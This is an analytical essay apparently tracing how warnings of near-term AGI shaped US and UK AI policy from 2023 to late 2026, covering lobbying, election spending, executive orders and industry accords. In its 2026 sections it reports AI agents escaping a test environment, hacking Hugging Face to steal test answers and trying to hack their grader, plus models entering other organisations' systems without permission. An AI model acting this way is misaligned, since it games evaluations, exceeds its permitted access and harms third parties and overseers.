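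None of Carson's proposals requires believing that AGI is near. A senator who expects it in 2060 could still want to know when an AI agent breaks into another company's servers. This makes the proposals easier to support, but their adoption wouldn't show that the senator accepted a short timeline. Congress was slow to respond in any case. Irwin (2026) found lawmakers busy with other things early that month in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, and CBS News published *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) three days before Carson's article.

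Individuals can get a hearing too. In a November post for people who work on AI, *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) reported that congressional staff were keen to hear from current and former lab employees. He advised readers to ask their representative's office for the staffer who handles technology, to say that they live in the district, and to bring a memo of no more than three pages. He said this would take several hours. Staffers sometimes write bills or amendments themselves, and many don't know whom to trust on AI, so a short meeting could matter. But ethanelasky wanted more people to go, so he had a reason to be optimistic about their reception.

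### Placing staff in government

A fellow can work in an office for a year, much longer than a briefing, which usually lasts under an hour. The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people with technical knowledge, trains them in how government works, and pays many of them while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. In October 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows. By then, Horizon's AI fellows were working at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees that deal with science and commerce.

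This access is unusually deep because a staffer can help decide which outside experts a senator meets and which of their claims go into the briefing. It is also harder to trace than a public campaign, since staff work is mostly confidential. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan, and its fellows answer to the offices that host them. *Politico* documented who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it did not show that a fellow was responsible for any clause in a law. A researcher could look for an effect by comparing offices that hosted a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

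### Changing a bill's wording

Anthropic left an unusually clear record of the legislation it wanted in California. In July 2024 it wrote to legislators asking for changes to SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. It wanted to drop a proposed state agency and limit the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. The next month the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, made several of these changes and publicly credited Anthropic. Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

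This is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the text, because Wiener changed the wording after the company's request and said why. Other companies had raised some of the same objections, so he might have given way without Anthropic's letter. The company's influence also weakened the bill, although its leaders were warning of catastrophe at the time. Two years later, Anthropic's political allies were supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Public First, an election network that Anthropic funds, gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing him. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

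### The case for speed

A belief that AGI is near can also be a reason to hurry, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay he published in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI dismissed him. He estimated that more computing power and better algorithms each raised effective compute about threefold a year, or about tenfold together. He wrote that a similar rate of growth had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student in four years. He thought another jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

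Aschenbrenner concluded from this forecast that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He wanted AI companies to protect their secrets much better and to build their largest data centres in America, and he predicted that the government would eventually take charge of building superintelligence. His argument supports building AI quickly, but not a hands-off policy toward the companies. He also started an investment fund based on his view of AI, so he stands to profit if investors come to share it.

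In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Aschenbrenner had used the same comparison five months earlier in an essay widely read in technology circles. But people had been comparing AI to the atomic bomb for years, and the commission's job is to assess risks from China, so it may have reached the idea without him. To establish his influence, one would need drafts or testimony showing that its members took the idea from him.

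David Sacks made the case from inside government after becoming the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. In *Why do Public Servants Become Policy Entrepreneurs?* (2024), Petridou, Sparf and Becker found that some officials start with a policy preference and look for chances to act on it. Sacks fits this description well, as he wanted a single light federal standard for AI instead of varying state laws. When Congress declined to override the state laws, President Trump signed an executive order against them in December 2025. The order gave Sacks joint responsibility for recommending federal legislation.

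A government post like Sacks's is better evidence of influence than a meeting or a famous reader, although Trump already opposed Biden's AI rules when he appointed him. Sacks did not rely on short timelines. In August 2025 he wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong, and he cited this as a reason to worry less about catastrophe. He and Aschenbrenner both wanted America to beat China, though they disagreed about how soon AGI would come.

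The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has taken this case into elections. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, are among the main donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the network believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override the states' laws. Hashim said more bluntly that the network aimed to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation".

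### Who pays

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November, a total Gage takes from Transformer's tracker. Groups that Transformer classes as "pro-innovation" spent $27.9 million, and those it classes as "pro-safety" spent $44.4 million. Transformer isn't a neutral observer, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, but its figures come from official filings that anyone can check.

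| Tracker's label | Network | Money behind it | What it argues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-innovation | Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Regulation entrenches large companies and helps China |
| Pro-safety | Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit; Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so its developers need binding rules |
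| Pro-safety | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | The problem is who controls AI |

Gage points out that groups under the same label can differ widely. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which she calls AI populists, attack the industry's political power and would have reason to do so even if AGI were a century away. The $44.4 million therefore can't all be counted as money spent on the claim that AGI is near. The spending in the smaller total is mixed too. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

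Donations were much larger than spending. Campaign Legal Center's figure of over $180 million covers what AI companies, executives and investors gave, while the tracker covers only what super PACs spent independently to support or oppose candidates. Some of the money went to nonprofits that don't have to disclose their donors, and some remained unspent. Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October. This is slightly above Gage's later figure, possibly because the two counts cover different groups or expenses.

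The largest single effort had limited success. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The spending may have helped defeat Bores and may have frightened other candidates, but it didn't put an opponent of regulation in the seat. Brockman also withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. This donation was presumably separate from the money in Gage's figure, which comes from filings of money already given.

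Philanthropic donors fund most of the less public work. Coefficient Giving has funded Horizon and the Tarbell Center, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has backed ControlAI. Tallinn also led an early investment round in Anthropic, so he, like Moskovitz, has funded both AI development and warnings about it.

### The complaint about a small network

Critics argue that a few rich donors have given one set of beliefs far more access to government than its public support would justify. They cite the fellowships as evidence, but RAND, a large research organisation, is a stronger example. In December 2023 *Politico* reported that RAND had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirements for the most powerful models. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. If *Politico*'s account is right,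 RAND had influence over policy as well as access to policymakers, but the order lasted only until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

The network's defenders reply that government needs the help. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since 1973, and few congressional offices can afford their own AI expert. Officials who turn down help from philanthropists may end up relying on companies instead. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise their own ignorance and seek expertise from dominant technology companies, which it calls "not disinterested". Birhane, Angius and colleagues argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the AI industry has gained unprecedented political power over the past decade. By this reasoning, the donors have much less influence than the industry and only partly offset it.

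That reply was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. Anthropic has put $40 million behind Public First, so part of the safety side's money comes from industry, and in the 2026 elections the "pro-safety" groups outspent their opponents. Carson closely connects the advocacy to this money, since he leads a group that asks Congress to heed Amodei's warnings and also speaks for Public First. Campaign Legal Center objects that the money from both sides' donors drowns out everyone else.

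But the claim has spread beyond the people these donors fund to make it. In November 2026 the Center for American Progress, a large think tank close to the Democratic Party, called automated AI research a significant and urgent threat. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposed a committee of both houses to deal with it. This doesn't prove that the network persuaded the think tank, which could have reached the same view from that summer's news.

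The complaint about money may affect the law. According to ethanelasky, people involved in drafting a federal bill have discussed rules for the independent organisations that would check AI systems. One version would exclude any group funded by donors with ties to an AI lab, which could rule out groups that take Coefficient Giving's money. Another would make these organisations wait some time before hiring anyone who has resigned from a lab. He heard this in private conversations and could not share any drafts, so his account is weak evidence of what Congress will do. Such rules would reduce conflicts of interest, but they could disqualify some of the people who know most about how AI companies work.

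## Policy windows from ChatGPT to mid-2026

Between late 2022 and mid-2026, three policy windows opened for advanced AI. ChatGPT's popularity opened the first in 2023, a change of government opened the second in 2025, and a model unusually good at hacking opened the third in April 2026. Insiders said throughout that AGI was near, but policy changed direction. Governments moved towards oversight in 2023, and the United States moved away from it in 2025 and partly back in 2026.

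### 2023: ChatGPT and the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which let legislators try a capable system for themselves. The earlier federal strategy papers that Schiff studied had hardly mentioned warnings about advanced AI.

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had once thought that AI was 30 to 50 years from surpassing people, and now guessed 5 to 20.

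At the end of May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the world should give preventing human extinction by AI the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed this one. It gave no date and didn't ask anyone to slow down, so people who disagreed about both could sign it, and governments could easily agree with it while doing very little.

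Altman had been more specific two weeks earlier, when he asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable models. In July Amodei told the same subcommittee that AI might be able to help with large-scale biological attacks within two to three years.

Altman's licensing agency would have needed a new law, and nobody had reliable tests for deciding which models deserved a licence. The Biden administration instead acted under existing law. Its executive order of 30 October 2023 invoked the Defense Production Act to make companies training the largest models share certain safety test results with the government, as *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) recounts. The order's general reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, probably more than any company had used to train a model by then. The requirement was therefore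 easy to accept at first, which in Kingdon's account helps a proposal survive.

Insiders were not the only influence on the order. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

Congress held hearings and private forums with company leaders but passed no general AI safety law. The window in Washington closed when Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's order, won the November 2024 election.

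### How the claim reached Rishi Sunak

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that proposed no new AI regulator and mentioned existential risk from AGI only in passing. In October Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech that, in the most extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely.

Several people carried the claim to Rishi Sunak in 2023. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, published a *Financial Times* essay in April that called for slowing the race to "God-like AI". On 24 May Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met Sunak in Downing Street, and the statement released afterwards listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. When the extinction statement appeared six days later, Sunak said the government was looking at the matter very carefully. In June he announced an international summit on AI safety and put Hogarth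 in charge of a government AI taskforce. Matt Clifford, another technology investor, helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative.

The taskforce is an example of a solution that existed before its problem. The government had announced it in April with £100 million, largely to help Britain build and adopt its own AI, so Sunak didn't have to find money or create an organisation from nothing after the lab leaders' visit. Under Hogarth the taskforce concentrated on safety research, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

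This sequence shows that insiders had access to the government and that its language changed soon after they used that access. It doesn't show how far they persuaded Sunak, who also wanted Britain to have a leading role in technology after Brexit. A summit gave him that role without imposing anything on companies, and he said he was in no rush to regulate.

The summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but no law required them to. Sunak lost office in July 2024 without introducing an AI bill.

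### 2025: near AGI as a reason for speed

The change of administration in Washington opened a policy window for people who wanted less regulation, and their main proposal was ready because it was to undo Biden's rules. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another order that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

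In February Vance told the Paris AI summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the Commerce Department, which had set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

Insiders had not lengthened their timelines. Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wrote that AI might amount to a new country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic repeated the forecast in a March submission to the White House. It used the forecast to support both caution and speed, asking for government testing of models and 50 gigawatts of extra power for the AI industry by 2027. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised faster permits for data centres. It also gave CAISI significant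 responsibilities (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The administration received thousands of other submissions, so the plan's overlap with Anthropic's requests is weak evidence that the company's forecast made a difference.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is a clearer case of an official repeating a short timeline. In May 2025 she said that AI had been expected to approach human reasoning around 2050 but was now expected to do so in 2026. She used this to argue for a more flexible EU budget. When researchers asked for the evidence, the Commission pointed to statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, among other things.

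Salvaggio had warned that March against tying policy to companies' promises of AGI. He noted that Klein and Buchanan changed their definition of AGI several times in one interview before settling on "systems that can replace human beings in cognitively demanding jobs", which he thought could describe a calculator. A term this loose can support almost any policy, although some officials who wanted speed, such as Sacks, didn't need the term.

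The administration had much less success with state AI laws, because it could revoke an executive order alone but needed Congress to override the states. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. On 18 November, Trump posted that overregulation by states threatened economic growth. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that his administration circulated a six-page draft order targeting state AI laws the next day. Trump signed a version in December. The administration asked Congress again to override the states in March 2026, but its proposal had not become law by June, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*.

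The window for deregulation began to close that spring. Sacks gave up his White House post in March, and in April an AI model gave other officials a reason to want oversight.

### 2026: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and briefed the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to find and fix flaws in their own software. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more.

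On the day the system card appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models (first reported in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026). In Kingdon's terms, Bessent was the problem broker. He presented the model as a danger to banks, and his colleagues already trusted him on banking.

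The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, did not usually work on AI day to day, but she was receptive to Bessent's concern about the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). She and Bessent met Amodei on 17 April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the meeting as a possible thaw between the government and Anthropic, which were fighting in court after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

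A proposal was also available. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some unreleased, and in early May it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Goldman points out that the administration was considering policies broadly similar to the Biden-era policies it had criticised. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said companies should release future models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

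Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. The draft called for companies to voluntarily submit new models for government review 90 days before release. Sacks called Trump that morning to warn that voluntary review might turn into licensing and help China, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Görgen, citing the *Washington Post*, adds that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump. Trump was under pressure from the other side too, as his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had just asked for mandatory testing. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

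### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, on 2 June. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places almost all its duties on government agencies:

- Within 30 days, agencies had to prioritise the defence of government computer systems and help local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure to get AI security tools.
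- In the same period the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes.
- Within 60 days, agencies had to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Also within 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

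The order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it doesn't require developers to submit models or delay releases. It also rules out using the section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing. That clause was already in the May draft, so Trump's main concession to the critics was to cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking and that the government might not tell them the results. But the order gives the NSA no power to demand a company's unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order provides no new money and that its protection will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

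One security executive told SecureWorld that voluntary review was the most a president could order without Congress. Biden's use of the Defense Production Act casts some doubt on this, and the Commerce Department soon used another legal power, export controls. On 12 June it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newer Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A company that Axios identifies as Amazon had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models.

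The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce had previously advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos again, and he later withdrew the controls altogether. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this in May, writing that without an orderly process the government would improvise under pressure and overreach.

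### Whether Mythos persuaded officials more than forecasts had

Amodei wrote in June that most policymakers had been hard to convince in 2023 and 2024, when the dangers were still in the future, and that Mythos and similar evidence had made the dangers "undeniable". He has an obvious interest in this account because it makes his earlier warnings and his company's model look good.

The best evidence for his view is that officials in the same administration changed course within weeks. They had heard short timelines for more than a year, and Vance had read *AI 2027*, but they had adopted no new oversight. They could also check the claim about Mythos, unlike a forecast for 2027. The NSA was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products by May, according to Platformer.

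The order's content also suggests that Mythos convinced officials that AI could hack, but not that AGI was near. Amodei wanted mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The order's testing provisions cover only cyberattacks, the danger that Mythos had demonstrated. The text doesn't mention AGI or loss of control.

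By April, Sacks, the strongest opponent of oversight, had also just left, and hostility to data centres was setting the administration against some of its own voters. Anthropic's evidence also reached the White House through the Treasury secretary, who was more welcome there than Amodei. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Mythos accelerated work on AI policy that was already under way. These causes can't be separated with only one administration and one model to study.

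The demonstration also did not lead to a stronger executive order. Biden's 2023 order imposed a duty on companies when the worst dangers were still forecasts, while Trump's asked for volunteers after a model had found flaws in every major operating system. The difference probably reflects the two presidents' attitudes to regulation. Evidence can put a subject on the government agenda, but the people in office still choose the remedy. Mythos appears to have had more influence if the June export controls count as part of the response. Those controls, which also followed a report about what a model could already do, had more immediate force than anything in Biden's order.

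### Which outcomes lasted

| | 2023 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What opened the window | ChatGPT and public warnings | New US administration | Mythos Preview's hacking ability |
| Insiders' claims | Possible extinction; superhuman AI in perhaps 5 to 20 years | Powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 | Powerful AI in a year or two; serious cyber risk now |
| Ready proposal | Reporting under existing law; a British taskforce | Repeal of Biden's order; override of state laws | Government testing before release |
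| Who pushed it | Lab leaders, Hogarth and Clifford in Britain; White House staff in the US | Sacks and Vance | Bessent and Wiles |
| Decision | US reporting duty; Bletchley declaration; safety institutes | Repeal; executive order against state laws | Voluntary review; brief export controls |
| Why the window closed | Elections in both countries | Sacks's departure, then Mythos | Trump signed a mild order |

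The duties on companies were short-lived. Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months, and Commerce lifted its export controls on Anthropic within weeks. Biden's order remains repealed, although Congress has not overridden state AI laws. Agencies finished the voluntary testing scheme in August 2026, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

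The institutes founded in 2023 have lasted best, perhaps because new governments could put their staff to new uses. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept it running. The American institute survived under an administration that disliked its original purpose, and it was available to test models when Mythos appeared. It may be the most useful thing the 2023 warnings achieved in Washington, because officials who had paid little attention to AGI forecasts inherited an organisation that others had built partly in response to those forecasts.

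The centre's independence is less secure. By November 2026 it had a third name, which included the words "Super Intelligence". According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

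## The warnings of summer and autumn 2026, traced step by step

When Trump signed his order on voluntary testing in June 2026, his officials were mainly worried that people would use AI for hacking. From July, insiders warned more broadly that AI companies were about to automate their own research and might lose control of the result. By early December, the insiders had gained a lot of attention in Washington and a voluntary agreement, but no new federal law.

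### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, but it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said the model was its own. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The model got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

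Later accounts made the incident sound stranger. Kokotajlo told senators that about a thousand agents had taken part and had known the attack was outside their task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and he called the economic damage minimal.

The incident was sudden and unusual and had a named victim, so it comes close to Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event. Unlike a plane crash, however, the break-in did little damage, so people who wanted action on AI had to explain why it mattered. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave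 no probability, but anyone can check between March and September 2027 whether AI has become that capable.

Reports of other incidents also made it harder to dismiss the attack as one company's mistake. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident. These incidents were still poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, since a system can be good at hacking and bad at obeying instructions without being able to do most intellectual work.

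### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

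The copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly a quarter withheld their names even though two of the employers had given their approval. By the next day the total had reached 1,224, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The letter contains a cautious version of the imminent-AGI claim. It opens by saying that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Like the extinction statement of 2023, it gives no date. The request is also an admission that nobody yet had a workable way to slow AI down. In Kingdon's account, specialists work out such methods before a policy window opens.

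Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that momentum for pausing or pacing AI had reached a "historic tipping point", although no lab could risk slowing down alone. Administration officials circulated a draft executive order that summer to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, but the order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

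### Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, who was 27 and worked on the first stage of training AI models, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out Coxon's argument more fully than most reports did. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

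According to Solender, Coxon gave up his shares when he left. That is good evidence of his sincerity, but not of how near AGI is.

Hubinger's reply the next day probably mattered as much as the resignation, because he still led alignment science at Anthropic. He wrote that the company was "not clearly on track" to have a plan for controlling superintelligence, and an employee in that position has little to gain by saying so. But he published no calculation to support his 10% figure.

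### Amodei's essay and nine hours of agreement

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In 2023 he had thought that slowing down made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compared working on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

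Besides the Hugging Face incident, he gave one reason for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was now describing automated research as already under way rather than forecasting it. Officials can ask for evidence of a claim about the present, and METR's November report on Anthropic's pace later provided some.

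His proposal had three steps, beginning with outside evaluators in each company and ending with agreements between governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release under a global body would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

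*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei, though their companies rarely agree. Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too, and said the company didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety. The wider industry was less united, and by 16 September the Associated Press was reporting on its disagreements in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026).

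### Congress

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action in the three days after Coxon's post. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Their proposals differed greatly in how much they would require:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill to make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.
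- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties.
- A group of senators from both parties was working on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but had published no text.

As with Carson's proposals, members could support these measures without believing the warning. Moran also wrote that "we need AI to flourish". The senior Democrat who told Solender that Coxon was wrong said that extreme predictions undermine the people who make them. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, because it would spare their own staff from learning about AI. Some other members disliked the idea because the new committee might take work away from existing ones.

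Speaker Mike Johnson, who controlled what the House voted on, declined to hurry. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News. Johnson had already told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted members to meet with AI executives instead. In the Senate, Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing on AI testing and cyberattacks.

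eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP report, found no bill close to passing. Few sitting days remained, and responsibility for AI was scattered among committees that rarely work together. Congress didn't lack ideas, since members had already introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027.

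### The White House

Trump rejected the warnings on 13 September. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed the alarm on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Two weeks later he took credit for a response. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models:

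1. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack systems they were not meant to touch.
2. An internal team should check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

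The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated the work as finished.

The accord shows some influence from the summer's events. Its clause on unintended hacking closely matches what the OpenAI and Claude models had done, and Amodei had asked for outside evaluators 17 days earlier. But it contains nothing about how fast companies may develop AI, which was the point of his essay. It also lets each company choose its auditor and decide what the auditor may see.

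That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order makes government documents harder to interpret. A researcher who counted mentions of superintelligence, as Schiff counted references to ethics, would find a large increase after September 2026 even if no official had changed their mind about how powerful AI would become.

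Scott Bessent had brought the dangers of Mythos to the White House in April, but he did not do the same for this warning. On 3 October he criticised "alarmism without solutions" from some people in AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. When an interviewer mentioned executives asking for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

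The first complaint is hard to reconcile with Amodei's three steps, whatever their merits. The second is stronger, since Altman himself had said that OpenAI needn't wait for the government, but it doesn't address the executives' objection to slowing down alone. Bessent did act on one of the dangers. He had discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice premier in September, and the United States was planning to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. Trump had said the week before that he didn't want an AI safety deal with China.

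### The hearing on 30 September

The day after the accord, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, with Andy Kim as its senior Democrat. He gave his forecast for automated research and made two recommendations.

He wanted much more transparency. He said OpenAI had suffered several incidents with rogue swarms, including one that had seriously compromised the company's own infrastructure, but had let METR investigate only the attack on Hugging Face.

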